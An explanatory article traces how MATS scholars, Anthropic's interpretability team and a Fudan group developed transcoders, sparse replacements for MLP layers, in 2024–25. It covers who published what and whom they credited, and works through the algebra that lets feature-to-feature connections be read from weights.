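# Transcoders at MATS and Anthropic: concurrent work on sparse replacements for MLP layers

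## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and the two research groups

A transcoder is a neural network that imitates an MLP layer, one component of a language model, in a form that people can read more easily. Transcoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers split neural networks into understandable parts to try to work out how they compute their answers. Two groups developed the idea at about the same time, in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski worked on it as scholars in MATS, a training fellowship, where Neel Nanda mentored them. The other group was the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Both groups started from an existing tool, the sparse autoencoder, and ran into the same limitation.

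### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. Researchers call this running vector at each token position the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next.

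Each block has two layers. The attention layer contains several heads, which carry information between positions. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes every position separately. It computes a weighted sum of the stream's values for each neuron in a hidden layer, applies a function that lets positive values through and reduces most negative ones to nearly zero, and adds a combination of the results back to the stream.

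The curve, or nonlinearity, causes most of the difficulty in what follows, because it makes an input's effect on a neuron depend on what else is in the sentence. A neuron whose total is far below zero, for example, hardly reacts to an input that would move it a good deal in another context. Without the curve, an MLP layer would amount to a single matrix. MLP layers also have many neurons. GELU-1L, a one-layer model that Nanda trained for research, has a residual stream of 512 numbers and 1,024 neurons. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model in which the MATS team traced its circuits, has twelve blocks with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

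### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpreting an MLP layer neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, and a researcher then learns little from seeing that it is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

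The leading explanation is superposition. A model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, so training gives each concept its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. The overlap causes little interference when only a few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case, since most sentences have nothing to do with Korean or HTTP.

Anthropic's team first hoped to avoid the problem by building models in which very few neurons were active at a time. A toy calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows why it gave up on this. In the calculation, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and assigns equal probability to three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82.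 If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two meanings, even without superposition.

So the team left the model as it was and trained a second network to untangle it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the model's activations at one point and rebuilds them from a large dictionary of learned units called features. In symbols, it approximates an activation vector x as

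x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each f is how strongly that feature is active on this token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths and sets any negative ones to zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions. Training pulls two ways: the SAE pays a penalty for a poor reconstruction and another for the total strength of its features, so it learns to do the job with only a few of them switched on.

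Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Many of these features each responded to one recognisable thing, whereas the neurons had responded to several. But they had no satisfactory measure of a dictionary's quality and relied a good deal on inspecting features by hand.

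It was also unclear whether the model uses the directions an SAE finds. In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jack Lindsey described a first test on a four-layer transformer. He set a feature's strength to zero, or doubled it, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became, compared with other disturbances of similar size. Changing features worsened predictions more than chance would predict. He called the results preliminary, but they make it harder to dismiss SAE features as patterns that are meaningful only to humans.

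### Circuits and the obstacle in the MLP layer

Interpretability researchers want to know which features a model has and how it gets from one feature to the next. They describe the second with circuits, which are small parts of the network, drawn as graphs, that are responsible for particular behaviours. The nodes in early circuits were whole attention heads and MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, object that a model has few such components, so each one inevitably takes part in many unrelated computations. They wanted to use features as the nodes instead. They give the hypothetical example of a feature that seems to cause gender bias. Before removing it, an engineer would want to know which earlier features activate it and which later ones depend on it, because those links determine the side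 effects.

This sort of tracing is fairly manageable between attention layers and features, but it fails at MLP layers. Suppose an SAE on an MLP layer's output has found a feature, and a researcher wants to know which earlier features activate it. The feature's direction is dense, meaning it involves nearly all of the layer's neurons to some degree. Its strength is therefore a sum over thousands of neurons, each of which is a nonlinear function of many earlier features. The SAE gives a readable description of the layer's output but doesn't show how the layer computed it.

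Dunefsky tried a shortcut in his first MATS project, *Case studies in reverse engineering sparse autoencoder features*. For a given token in a given prompt, one can measure the slope of each neuron's activation function and treat the whole layer as linear at that point. The feature then corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream, and one can check which earlier components or tokens contribute to that direction. Anthropic's team was using a related gradient approximation for feature circuits in early 2024.

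The shortcut can be informative. One feature in GELU-1L seemed to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, but tracing it back to the token vectors showed that it also fired on a Hindi character. The shortcut can also mislead, as it did for a feature that fires on the "'t" in words like "don't". The linear approximation indicated that attention heads played no part, but a more reliable test, which swapped in activations from other inputs, indicated that they did. In a two-layer model, the links between first-layer and second-layer SAE features were dense, so even an accurate list of them would have been too long to read.

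A deeper problem is that the slopes change with the input, so the explanation holds for only one prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues later found a surname feature in GPT-2 small that illustrates this. Among the earlier features with the strongest links to it, one responds to pieces of Polish surnames, such as "kowski" and "owicz", and another to English surnames, such as Burnett and Hawkins. On a sentence about somebody called Hawkins, a method that explains only that sentence would identify the English-surname feature but miss the Polish one, which the researcher would find only by thinking to try a Polish name. Researchers can average over many prompts, but the result then depends on which prompts they choose. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, says more generally that circuit analysis with SAE features either yields circuits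 too large to handle or fails to separate what the model does on one input from what it does in general.

A transcoder deals with this by replacing the MLP layer. It receives the same input as the layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's output. Like an SAE, it has a very large number of features, only a few of which are active on any token. Each feature detects one direction in the residual stream and, when active, writes another direction back. A researcher who trusts the replacement can ignore the original neurons and follow the computation from feature to feature. Dunefsky and colleagues compare an SAE to a debugger that shows a program's variables at a chosen point, and a transcoder to a readable replacement for one of the program's subroutines. That trust may be misplaced, because training makes the transcoder's output resemble the layer's, but two programs can produce the same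 output through quite different computations.

### MATS and Anthropic's interpretability team

At MATS, people who want to work on AI safety spend a few months doing research supervised by established researchers. In 2024 the name stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars; it now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. The programme is divided into streams, each with a research agenda and one or more mentors who lead it. Streams now last twelve weeks, and fellows can apply to stay for another six or twelve months. The transcoder work came out of the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS 5.0, which had ten weeks of research and a four-month extension, MATS 5.1. There were 63 scholars and 20 mentors, and MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists the transcoder paper among the cohort's results.

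Nanda ran his stream differently from the others. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in the organisers' retrospective on the cohort that he admitted 30 people to an online training course that began on 20 November 2023. For three weeks they attended lectures, programmed in pairs and read papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and Anthropic's earlier work on superposition. They then did a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose ten people to continue, based largely on the sprint. Dunefsky's study of the linear shortcut was a sprint project. Successful pairs continued their sprint topics in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024, meeting their mentor at least once a week.

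The extension ran from April to July. Scholars needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and, usually, outside funding; MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied. They used the extension mainly to finish work they had already started. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, participants told the organisers that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Many worked towards the 22 May deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

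Anthropic's team was a standing group of employees. In April 2024 it had 17 members, ten of whom had joined during 2023. The team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability anywhere, which would put about a third of them at Anthropic. The two groups were connected through Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He had earlier worked on transformer circuits at Anthropic, according to MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, and his trainees learned the subject partly from Anthropic's papers.

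The team publishes long papers and short notes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The papers give full methods and have many authors; *Towards Monosemanticity* has 24. The notes appear in an informal series called *Circuits Updates*. Some describe early work that may become a paper, and others make small points that the team doesn't expect to write up fully. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks during a few minutes at a lab meeting. Anthropic first described transcoders in one of these notes, months before anyone had published a detailed method or a thorough evaluation.

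## Who published what, when, and whom they credited

Several researchers had the idea of a transcoder within a few months of each other, and most published it informally, in forum posts and research notes. The dates show who published first. It is harder to tell who influenced whom, but the researchers' acknowledgements help. They link the MATS team to Anthropic's both at the start of the MATS project and in Anthropic's 2025 paper.

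*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, presented a method very similar to the MATS team's in the month after that team's first publication. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's full method, which uses cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can help predict the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one.

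| Date | Who | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller | "MLP stretchers", an experimental option in a code release |
| Winter 2023–24 | Slava Chalnev | A report on copying an MLP layer into a wider, sparser one |
| January 2024 | Anthropic | "Predicting Future Activations", a short note on three variants |
| 30 April 2024 | Dunefsky and colleagues | A forum post with a circuit method, tests, case studies and code |
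| May 2024 | Ge and colleagues | A paper with a closely related circuit method |
| 17 June 2024 | The MATS team again | *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, which NeurIPS accepted that year |
| 25 October 2024 | Anthropic | A note on crosscoders, whose features can span several layers |
| 27 March 2025 | Ameisen and colleagues | The full method with cross-layer transcoders |

### The first attempts

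The earliest transcoder in the public record was a side experiment by the interpretability researchers Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller. In late 2023 they released trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, along with training code that included an option for training transcoders, which they called MLP stretchers. In their example, the original layer has 1,024 neurons and the stretcher has 16,384. They thought features might behave like the neurons of a large enough model, so widening a layer could separate them.

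Marks credited Max Li with suggesting stretchers. Marks and Mueller thought the results were "decent" but decided not to pursue the idea, and Marks asked anyone who did to get in touch once they had findings to share. He and Mueller treated stretchers as another way to train a dictionary of features and didn't discuss using them to trace circuits.

Slava Chalnev came to the same design through distillation, which means training one network to copy another. He described his aim as "refactoring" the MLP layer, as programmers reorganise code without changing what it does. He argued that two MLPs that respond to every input in the same way are probably doing the same thing with the same features. A sparse copy should then show the features that the layer computes with, whereas an SAE might also pick up patterns in the activations that the layer never uses. He tried this on a two-layer model trained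 on simple stories and found the copy's features worse than an SAE's. A reader who had trained similar networks on a four-layer model disagreed, and thought Chalnev probably just needed a higher sparsity penalty.

Chalnev also argued that the approach is limited in principle, because a model may build up one feature across neurons in several consecutive MLP layers, and a sparse copy of a single layer will miss it. An SAE trained on the residual stream is more likely to capture the feature, since it must eventually appear there in finished form for later layers to use. He saw no equally clear way for sparse copies to capture such features. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, published over a year later, directly address this problem, though I know of no evidence that his report prompted them.

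Anthropic's note appeared in the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. Its authors were Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah. They suggested training a network to predict activations at a later place in the model than the ones it receives, so that it approximates a piece of the model's computation. Anthropic's team had been experimenting with three versions:

- predicting an MLP layer's neuron activations after the nonlinearity from their values before it;
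- predicting the MLP layer's final output from the residual stream that enters it;
- predicting an attention layer's output from the residual stream that enters it, using a wide attention block with some pressure towards sparsity.

Researchers now call the second version a transcoder. Both MLP versions gave interpretable features, but the team couldn't yet say with confidence whether these were better or worse than an SAE's. The attention version was at a very early stage, and the team hadn't decided how to make it sparse.

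They were much more definite about circuits. The network's input weights multiply directly with what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, and its output weights with what later layers read from it. The nonlinearity is inside each feature, between the input and output weights, so it no longer interferes with tracing a connection. The team called this a major benefit that made circuit analysis "much easier". It would let them extend to MLP layers the kind of analysis that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 Anthropic paper, had carried out for attention.

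The note is only a few paragraphs long and contains no measurements, training settings or worked circuits. A reader in January would have known what to build and why, but would still have had to work out how to trace circuits and find out whether the replacement was accurate enough to be worth tracing.

In the same issue, Brian Chen and Olah described a one-layer model they had trained to have sparse activations. One of its neurons responded to three unrelated kinds of text, including the "'s" in "it's" and the "of" in "many of", and no other neuron told the three apart. The model could still distinguish them by combining the neuron with information elsewhere in the residual stream. Chen and Olah suggested that this might be a case of "cross-layer superposition", which they expected to discuss further, and the team listed a toy model of it among the open problems it hoped outsiders would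 take up. So by January 2024 Anthropic had written about both networks that imitate a computation and features that don't belong to a single layer, the two ideas it combined in its 2025 method.

### The MATS post and paper

Dunefsky and colleagues published their post on the AI Alignment Forum on 30 April 2024. They called transcoders "an occasionally-discussed variant of SAEs" and said that Marks and Templeton's group had discussed them before. They claimed three contributions: training a transcoder for each of the twelve MLP layers in GPT-2 small, comparing transcoders with SAEs in detail, and working out how to use transcoders for circuit analysis, which they believed nobody had done in this way before.

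*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* followed seven weeks later. In it, the three researchers describe transcoders as "proposed, but not explored" by Templeton and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. That is roughly fair, since both groups had trained some transcoders, but one had dropped the idea and the other had reported its findings in a couple of sentences.

It isn't known who coined the name "transcoder", which was in use before anyone had published a full method under it. Marks had called the networks input-output SAEs, and Anthropic's note gave them no name beyond the description in its title. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote that they had heard "transcoder" through the "MATS grapevine" and didn't know where it came from. A commenter on the post pointed to an earlier use of the word for something similar but substantially different. Problems with that earlier version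 had helped interest the commenter's group in the kind the MATS team trained.

The post also lists who did what. Nanda supervised the project and had the initial idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer features. Dunefsky worked out the mathematics of the circuit analysis, wrote the code, and ran the experiments and case studies. Chlenski trained the twelve transcoders, searched for good training settings, and took part in discussions of the method.

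In the post, the team thanks Batson and Tom Henighan, both of Anthropic, along with Arthur Conmy and Tom Lieberum, for helpful discussions. In the paper, the team credits Batson with a discussion "that inspired us to investigate transcoders in the first place". Batson was one of the four people who wrote the January note.

This is consistent with the credit to Nanda, since Batson may have persuaded the team that transcoders were worth investigating and Nanda may have seen how to use them. Dunefsky also had reason to see the value of the suggestion, because the linear shortcut from his first MATS project had misled him and the January note described what looked like a way to do without it. The conversation must have taken place before the end of April, but it could have been before or after Anthropic published the note.

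Other people had similar ideas. One commenter wrote that their group had been planning to train similar sparse MLPs that week. Another, with Chris Mathwin and Dennis Akar, had recently published a related design for attention layers. Somebody else would probably have published a transcoder study in 2024 if the MATS team had not.

### A similar method from Fudan

Ge and colleagues also replaced the MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders, which they trained with the same objective as the MATS team.

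The Anthropic team presents transcoders as its own new method but uses the same name as the MATS team. The shared name suggests that the Anthropic team had heard the term elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the method also came from elsewhere, since a group can adopt a name late in a project.

The Fudan researchers had also tried to trace features through MLP layers before they turned to transcoders. Several of them had studied a model that plays the board game Othello, in work that Anthropic's team summarised in March 2024. They trained separate SAEs on the model's word embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and used the model's weights to trace features in later layers back to features in earlier ones. To get through an MLP layer, they held fixed which neurons were active for the example in question. Dunefsky had used a similar shortcut, and both methods could explain only one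 input at a time.

Both methods calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one on a given input by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by a number that depends only on the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads. This number is the same for every input, a property Ge and colleagues call edge invariance. If an earlier feature was the main reason a later one became active on one input, it will probably have the same effect on other inputs, unless a different feature counteracts it. For links that run through attention, both groups also treat how much each token attends to the others as fixed.

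The Fudan method goes further than the MATS one in explaining attention. The MATS team treats the attention weights as given. Ge and colleagues start the same way, but then ask why an important head attended where it did. A head's attention score depends on two positions, so they break it down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

One of their examples is the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", the correct next token is "M", and a feature that promotes single capital letters activates. They traced 35% of its strength to one feature on the first "M" and another 33% to seven supporting features. Most of this passed through a single attention head. The strongest feature pairs behind the head's attention to the first "M" linked features for "Web" at the current position to features at the earlier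 one that recorded "Web" as the previous token, so the head attended to the token that had followed "Web" before.

A second example is a feature that is active inside square brackets. In a string such as "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a feature for the opening bracket supplied about 104% of the inside-brackets feature's strength at the "1", 103% at the "2" and 314% at the "3". Contributions can exceed 100% because others are negative, and the main negative contribution came from a feature for closing brackets. Before the "3", two brackets have opened and one has closed, so the positive and negative contributions are both large.

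Graphs of this kind contain far too many features to read, and the two groups prune them differently. The MATS team works backwards from the feature it wants to explain and keeps a fixed number of the strongest paths at each step. Ge and colleagues also work backwards, but they immediately discard any feature whose contribution to the final result falls below a threshold, so they don't count what earlier features contribute through it. The usual alternative is to compute every contribution first and prune afterwards.

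They compared the two ways of pruning on a task in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". At the same number of features, immediate pruning preserved more of the model's preference for the right answer. The test covered only 20 examples of one task, which is weak evidence for a general advantage. They also largely confirmed what earlier researchers had found about the attention heads involved in this task. However, they found subtle differences between the circuits for this sentence and for one that begins "When John and Mary", which earlier work had treated as the same case.

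### From the January note to *Circuit Tracing*

Anthropic's published circuit work at first took a different approach. In March 2024, Batson, Chen and Andy Jones described how to find the parts of an 18-layer model that recall which sport an athlete plays. They used an ordinary SAE trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. For the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they scored each feature active on "Jordan" by multiplying its strength by its estimated effect on the model's preference for "basketball" over "golf".

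One feature ranked clearly first, and it also responded to words like "layup" and "point guard". The researchers then found many attention heads, spread over several layers, that turned this feature into basketball-related output. The same heads did the equivalent for baseball and tennis. This method quickly identified important components from a single sentence, but it didn't require following a computation through an MLP layer. The MATS team cites this work in its paper.

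Anthropic's team published its note on crosscoders on 25 October 2024 and the full method, in *Circuit Tracing*, on 27 March 2025. All four people who wrote the January note also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, and Batson is its corresponding author.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic they use to build their graphs as "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, the MATS team, extended to cross-layer transcoders. In their review of earlier research, they name the MATS and Fudan papers as the work most similar to their own. All three groups use transcoders to trace contributions on individual prompts and also study connections that hold regardless of the prompt.

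They also trace part of the approach to an earlier Anthropic paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which they say had already discussed how one might extend its analysis to MLP layers in essentially the way they do. Nanda co-authored that paper while at Anthropic, so it also connects the two groups.

The Anthropic team lists four differences between their work and the MATS and Fudan papers. Their features span layers, so one feature can replace several near-duplicates. They prune more globally, estimating each feature's influence on the output along all paths together, whereas the MATS team builds its graph from the strongest individual paths. Their interface for exploring the graphs is more powerful. Their graphs also include error nodes, which represent the part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

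The last of these may not be a real difference. The algorithm in the MATS post ends by adding error nodes to the graph, a technique that Dunefsky and colleagues credit to earlier work by Marks and others. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes this step less firmly, stating in an appendix that error nodes "can be added". Ge and colleagues also include error terms in their graphs, but remove them before looking for a circuit because nobody can interpret them.

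The groups still use error nodes differently. The MATS team's error nodes combine the transcoder's errors, constant terms and any paths that the search left out, so that the contributions to each feature add up correctly. Anthropic represents the transcoder's errors separately and includes them from the start, so a researcher can see how much of a result comes from computation that the features don't capture. Ameisen and colleagues would have been more accurate to claim a fuller use of error nodes rather than their inclusion.

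*Circuit Tracing* acknowledges thirty-five people for reviewing an early version, including Nanda, Marks and Conmy but not Dunefsky or Chlenski. Marks also helped build a model with hidden goals that Anthropic used in one of its case studies.

### Concurrence, independence and priority

Anthropic's team was training transcoders by January 2024, and the MATS team had a full set by the end of April. But the two groups published their methods nearly eleven months apart, so "concurrent" describes the early research better than it describes the two main papers.

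Publication dates don't establish what Anthropic did with transcoders between January and October 2024. The team may have been tracing circuits with them throughout and held back the results until it had a version it liked, or it may equally have put the idea aside and returned to it after the MATS paper. The March note used an ordinary SAE, which is weak evidence that the team had put transcoders aside. Its early interest in cross-layer superposition is weak evidence that it was holding back results, since a team that already doubted single-layer features would have had a reason to wait. Small groups also leave work unpublished. When a reader asked, Dunefsky explained that he had tried adding a penalty to make the connections between transcoder and SAE features sparse. He paused the idea and left it out of the post because the features often responded to unrelated things and the connections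 looked odd.

The MATS and Anthropic groups each acknowledge the other's influence, so their work was not fully independent. A conversation with an Anthropic researcher started the MATS project, and Anthropic later built its graphs with essentially the MATS team's logic and had Nanda review the draft. The Fudan group more plausibly worked separately, given its earlier research on Othello, although it used the same name and drew on much of the same literature.

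Several people may well have thought of a sparse copy independently. Marks credited Li, Chalnev started from distillation, and Anthropic's note describes the idea as a variation on the SAE without crediting anyone. Even so, they had common starting points. Chalnev adapted code that Nanda had released for training SAEs, and Marks and Mueller borrowed part of their training procedure from the same code. *Towards Monosemanticity* was only a few months old, and many researchers were already training SAEs on MLP layers, so predicting the layer's output was a small change.

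Different groups were first to publish different parts of the work. Marks and Mueller were the first of these groups to describe a transcoder, and Anthropic was the first to publish an explanation of why it would help with circuits. The MATS team published the first circuit method and the first careful comparison with SAEs, at most about a month before the Fudan paper. Anthropic then introduced the cross-layer version. Researchers outside both groups have since assigned credit similarly, naming Li's group and Templeton's for the proposal and the MATS team for the first rigorous evaluation.

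## How transcoders work and why their connections can be read from weights

The MATS team's circuit method uses a short piece of algebra to express one feature's contribution to a later one as the earlier feature's strength times a number fixed by the transcoders' weights. A researcher can calculate that number without running the model.

### Architecture and training

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE. Its input x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP layer at one token position. Feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ and a bias cᵢ, which is a single number. The feature's strength is

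fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The total is large when x has a large component in the direction of eᵢ. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so a negative bias acts as a threshold that the dot product has to exceed before the feature activates.

The decoder multiplies each feature's decoder vector dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b:

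TC(x) = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

An SAE uses the same two formulas. The difference is in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives for both:

SAE loss = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Transcoder loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the network's output and its target. An SAE's target is its own input, while a transcoder's target is the MLP layer's output for that input. The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. Researchers choose the penalty's weight, λ. A higher λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the network easier to interpret but less accurate at reproducing its target.

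A transcoder is most comparable to an SAE trained on an MLP layer's output. Both are trained to produce that output, but the SAE receives the output itself, whereas the transcoder has to compute it from the layer's input. To train a transcoder, researchers run the language model on ordinary text and record the layer's inputs and outputs. Needing both makes training somewhat more cumbersome than for an SAE. The language model itself doesn't change during training.

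An SAE feature's encoder and decoder vectors both refer to the same point in the model, whereas a transcoder feature reads from the MLP layer's input and writes to its output. For example, a transcoder feature might detect a mention of Michael Jordan and write a direction that later layers use as a signal for basketball.

### Calculating one feature's contribution to another

Suppose feature j in a later layer is active, and a researcher wants to know how much of its activity is due to feature i in an earlier layer. Before the ReLU, feature j's total is

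eⱼ · x + cⱼ

where x is now the stream entering the later layer. This total is the feature's pre-activation. Because the stream is a sum, the researcher can split eⱼ · x into separate dot products: one for each earlier attention or MLP layer, plus one for the token's starting vector.

Take the number for feature i's layer, which is eⱼ · MLP(x), with x here the stream that entered that earlier layer. If the transcoder is accurate, its output can replace MLP(x), and the number becomes

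eⱼ · b + f₁(d₁ · eⱼ) + f₂(d₂ · eⱼ) + f₃(d₃ · eⱼ) + …

Each feature in the earlier transcoder now has a term of its own:

contribution of i to j = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only fᵢ depends on the text. The dot product compares the direction that feature i writes with the direction that feature j reads, and both are fixed after training. The MATS team calls the dot product "input-invariant", and Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight, since it connects two features as an ordinary weight connects two neurons in consecutive layers. One matrix multiplication gives the connections from every feature in an earlier transcoder to feature j.

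An example with invented numbers shows how the two factors interact. Features A and B are in an earlier layer, and feature C is in a later one. The dot product with C's encoder vector is 0.3 for A's decoder vector and 1.0 for B's.

| Earlier feature | Connection to C | Strength on prompt 1 | Contribution | Strength on prompt 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
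| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The weight connecting B to C is more than three times the weight connecting A to C. A still contributes slightly more on the first prompt because it is four times as active as B. On the second prompt, A is off and the whole contribution comes from B. A researcher who had seen only the first prompt would rank A above B and would not know that B can excite C strongly on its own. But the researcher couldn't tell from the weights alone which of the two was responsible on a given prompt.

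Real features behave this way too. For the surname feature in GPT-2 small, the three first-layer features that contributed most on one prompt were not the ones with the strongest connections. The MATS team also ranked earlier features by their average contribution across a dataset and compared this with the ranking by weights. The two top-ten lists shared six features for one later feature and three for another. Each transcoder has over 20,000 features, so two random lists of ten would almost never share even one, but the strongest connections are still an unreliable guide to which features contribute most.

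Part of the mismatch comes from scale. Doubling a feature's decoder vector and halving its encoder vector and bias halves the feature's strength but leaves its output unchanged, along with its contribution to every later feature. Yet its input-independent connections to those features double. Training code commonly prevents this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one. That makes connections comparable, but some features still typically reach much higher strengths than others, and the weights don't show which.

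### Why SAE features don't allow the same calculation

Now suppose feature j belongs to an SAE trained on the later MLP layer's output. Its encoder vector reads what comes out of the layer, while feature i writes into the stream that goes in. The researcher therefore has to get through the layer's neurons. If neuron n reads direction uₙ and writes direction vₙ, and g is the curved function that each neuron applies, then (leaving out biases)

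eⱼ · MLP(x) = (eⱼ · v₁) g(u₁ · x) + (eⱼ · v₂) g(u₂ · x) + …

Here x is inside the curve in every term, so the sum no longer splits into a separate part for each earlier feature. Dunefsky's earlier shortcut takes the gradient, the slope of the whole expression in every direction at the current x, and estimates feature i's contribution as

fᵢ × (dᵢ · gradient at x)

This looks like the transcoder formula, but the second factor changes with the text because each neuron's slope does. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and feature i raises both neurons' totals by the same amount. Feature j weights the first neuron positively and the second negatively, by equal amounts. No single number describes the connection between the two features, because it depends on which neurons are on. Feature i excites feature j when only the first neuron is on, suppresses it when only the second is on, and has no net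 effect when both are on.

In *Case studies in reverse engineering sparse autoencoder features*, Dunefsky and Chlenski had measured how much the gradient changes in practice. They took a second-layer SAE feature that responds to the quotation mark opening a value in a Python dictionary, such as the one before "John" in {'name': 'John'}. They calculated its gradient on 48 examples, spread evenly from low to high scores, and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 highest-scoring examples, 0.31 among the 24 lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups.

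So the gradient was fairly stable across examples where the feature was clearly active, but those examples were nearly useless for predicting the gradient on the rest. In a second test, the researchers added first-layer SAE features to the stream one at a time and checked whether the second-layer feature responded as the gradient predicted. The predictions were good near an example that strongly activated the feature and failed near one that didn't. The researchers suggested averaging gradients over many strongly activating examples, which might have given a usable approximation to an input-independent connection. They would still have had to check each feature, since its gradients might not agree across those examples.

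Other evidence suggests that the obstacle is only partial. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* reports sparse connections, found by training, between the features of SAEs placed before and after an MLP layer in Pythia-70M. A large fraction of the features after the layer behaved as if the model computed them linearly from those before it, despite the neurons' nonlinearity. For features like these, a fixed set of connections could work without a transcoder. But the connections come from a second round of fitting, and the remaining features still need another explanation.

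A transcoder's ReLUs don't cause this problem, because each one is inside a feature rather than between two. The same algebra works for the model's own neurons. A neuron also reads one direction and writes another, so its contribution to a later neuron is its activation times a fixed dot product. Ameisen and colleagues note that their procedure can run on neurons and would still produce useful insights. The algebra therefore gives transcoders an advantage over SAEs, for which it doesn't work, but not over neurons. Transcoders improve on neurons because fewer units are active at once and people can more often say what each one responds to.

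### Tracing features back to tokens

Each token's starting vector is also part of the stream, so the same formula applies to it. A token that is present counts as having a strength of 1, and its connection to a feature is the dot product of its starting vector with the feature's encoder vector. The MATS team calculates this dot product for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2, and sorts the results. They call the sorted list a de-embedding because the table of starting vectors is the model's embedding.

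The top of the list shows which tokens most activate the feature directly. The team recognised the Polish-surname feature from such a list, without needing any example text. A de-embedding also covers tokens too rare to appear among a feature's strongest examples in a dataset.

De-embeddings work best for features in the first MLP layer, where the model has done little to the token yet. Features in later layers often respond to information computed by earlier layers, which a direct comparison with token vectors leaves out. Dunefsky and Chlenski encountered this problem with the Python feature in their SAE study. Its direct de-embedding had uninterpretable tokens at the top, and the expected quotation mark ranked 159th out of some 48,000 tokens. When they traced the feature back through the first MLP layer to the tokens, the quotation mark rose only to 102nd, but the top of the list now included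 other ways of introducing a value, such as an equals sign followed by a quotation mark. They used the gradient shortcut at both layers, which may have produced some of the strange tokens.

With transcoders, the natural way to interpret a later feature is to find the first-layer features most strongly connected to it and then read their de-embeddings. This suits GPT-2 small in particular, because researchers suspect that its first MLP layer mostly enriches tokens' initial vectors.

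### Going through attention heads

So far both features have been at the same token position, but a feature active on one word often depends on features several words earlier, which reach it through attention heads. A head multiplies the stream at each earlier position by a fixed matrix W, then adds a weighted mixture of the results to the current position.

That multiplication is linear, but the choice of weights isn't. The MATS team therefore runs the model on the text, records the attention weights, and treats them as constants from then on. If a head gives weight a to the position where feature i is active, then feature i's contribution through that head to feature j is

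a × fᵢ × (W dᵢ · eⱼ)

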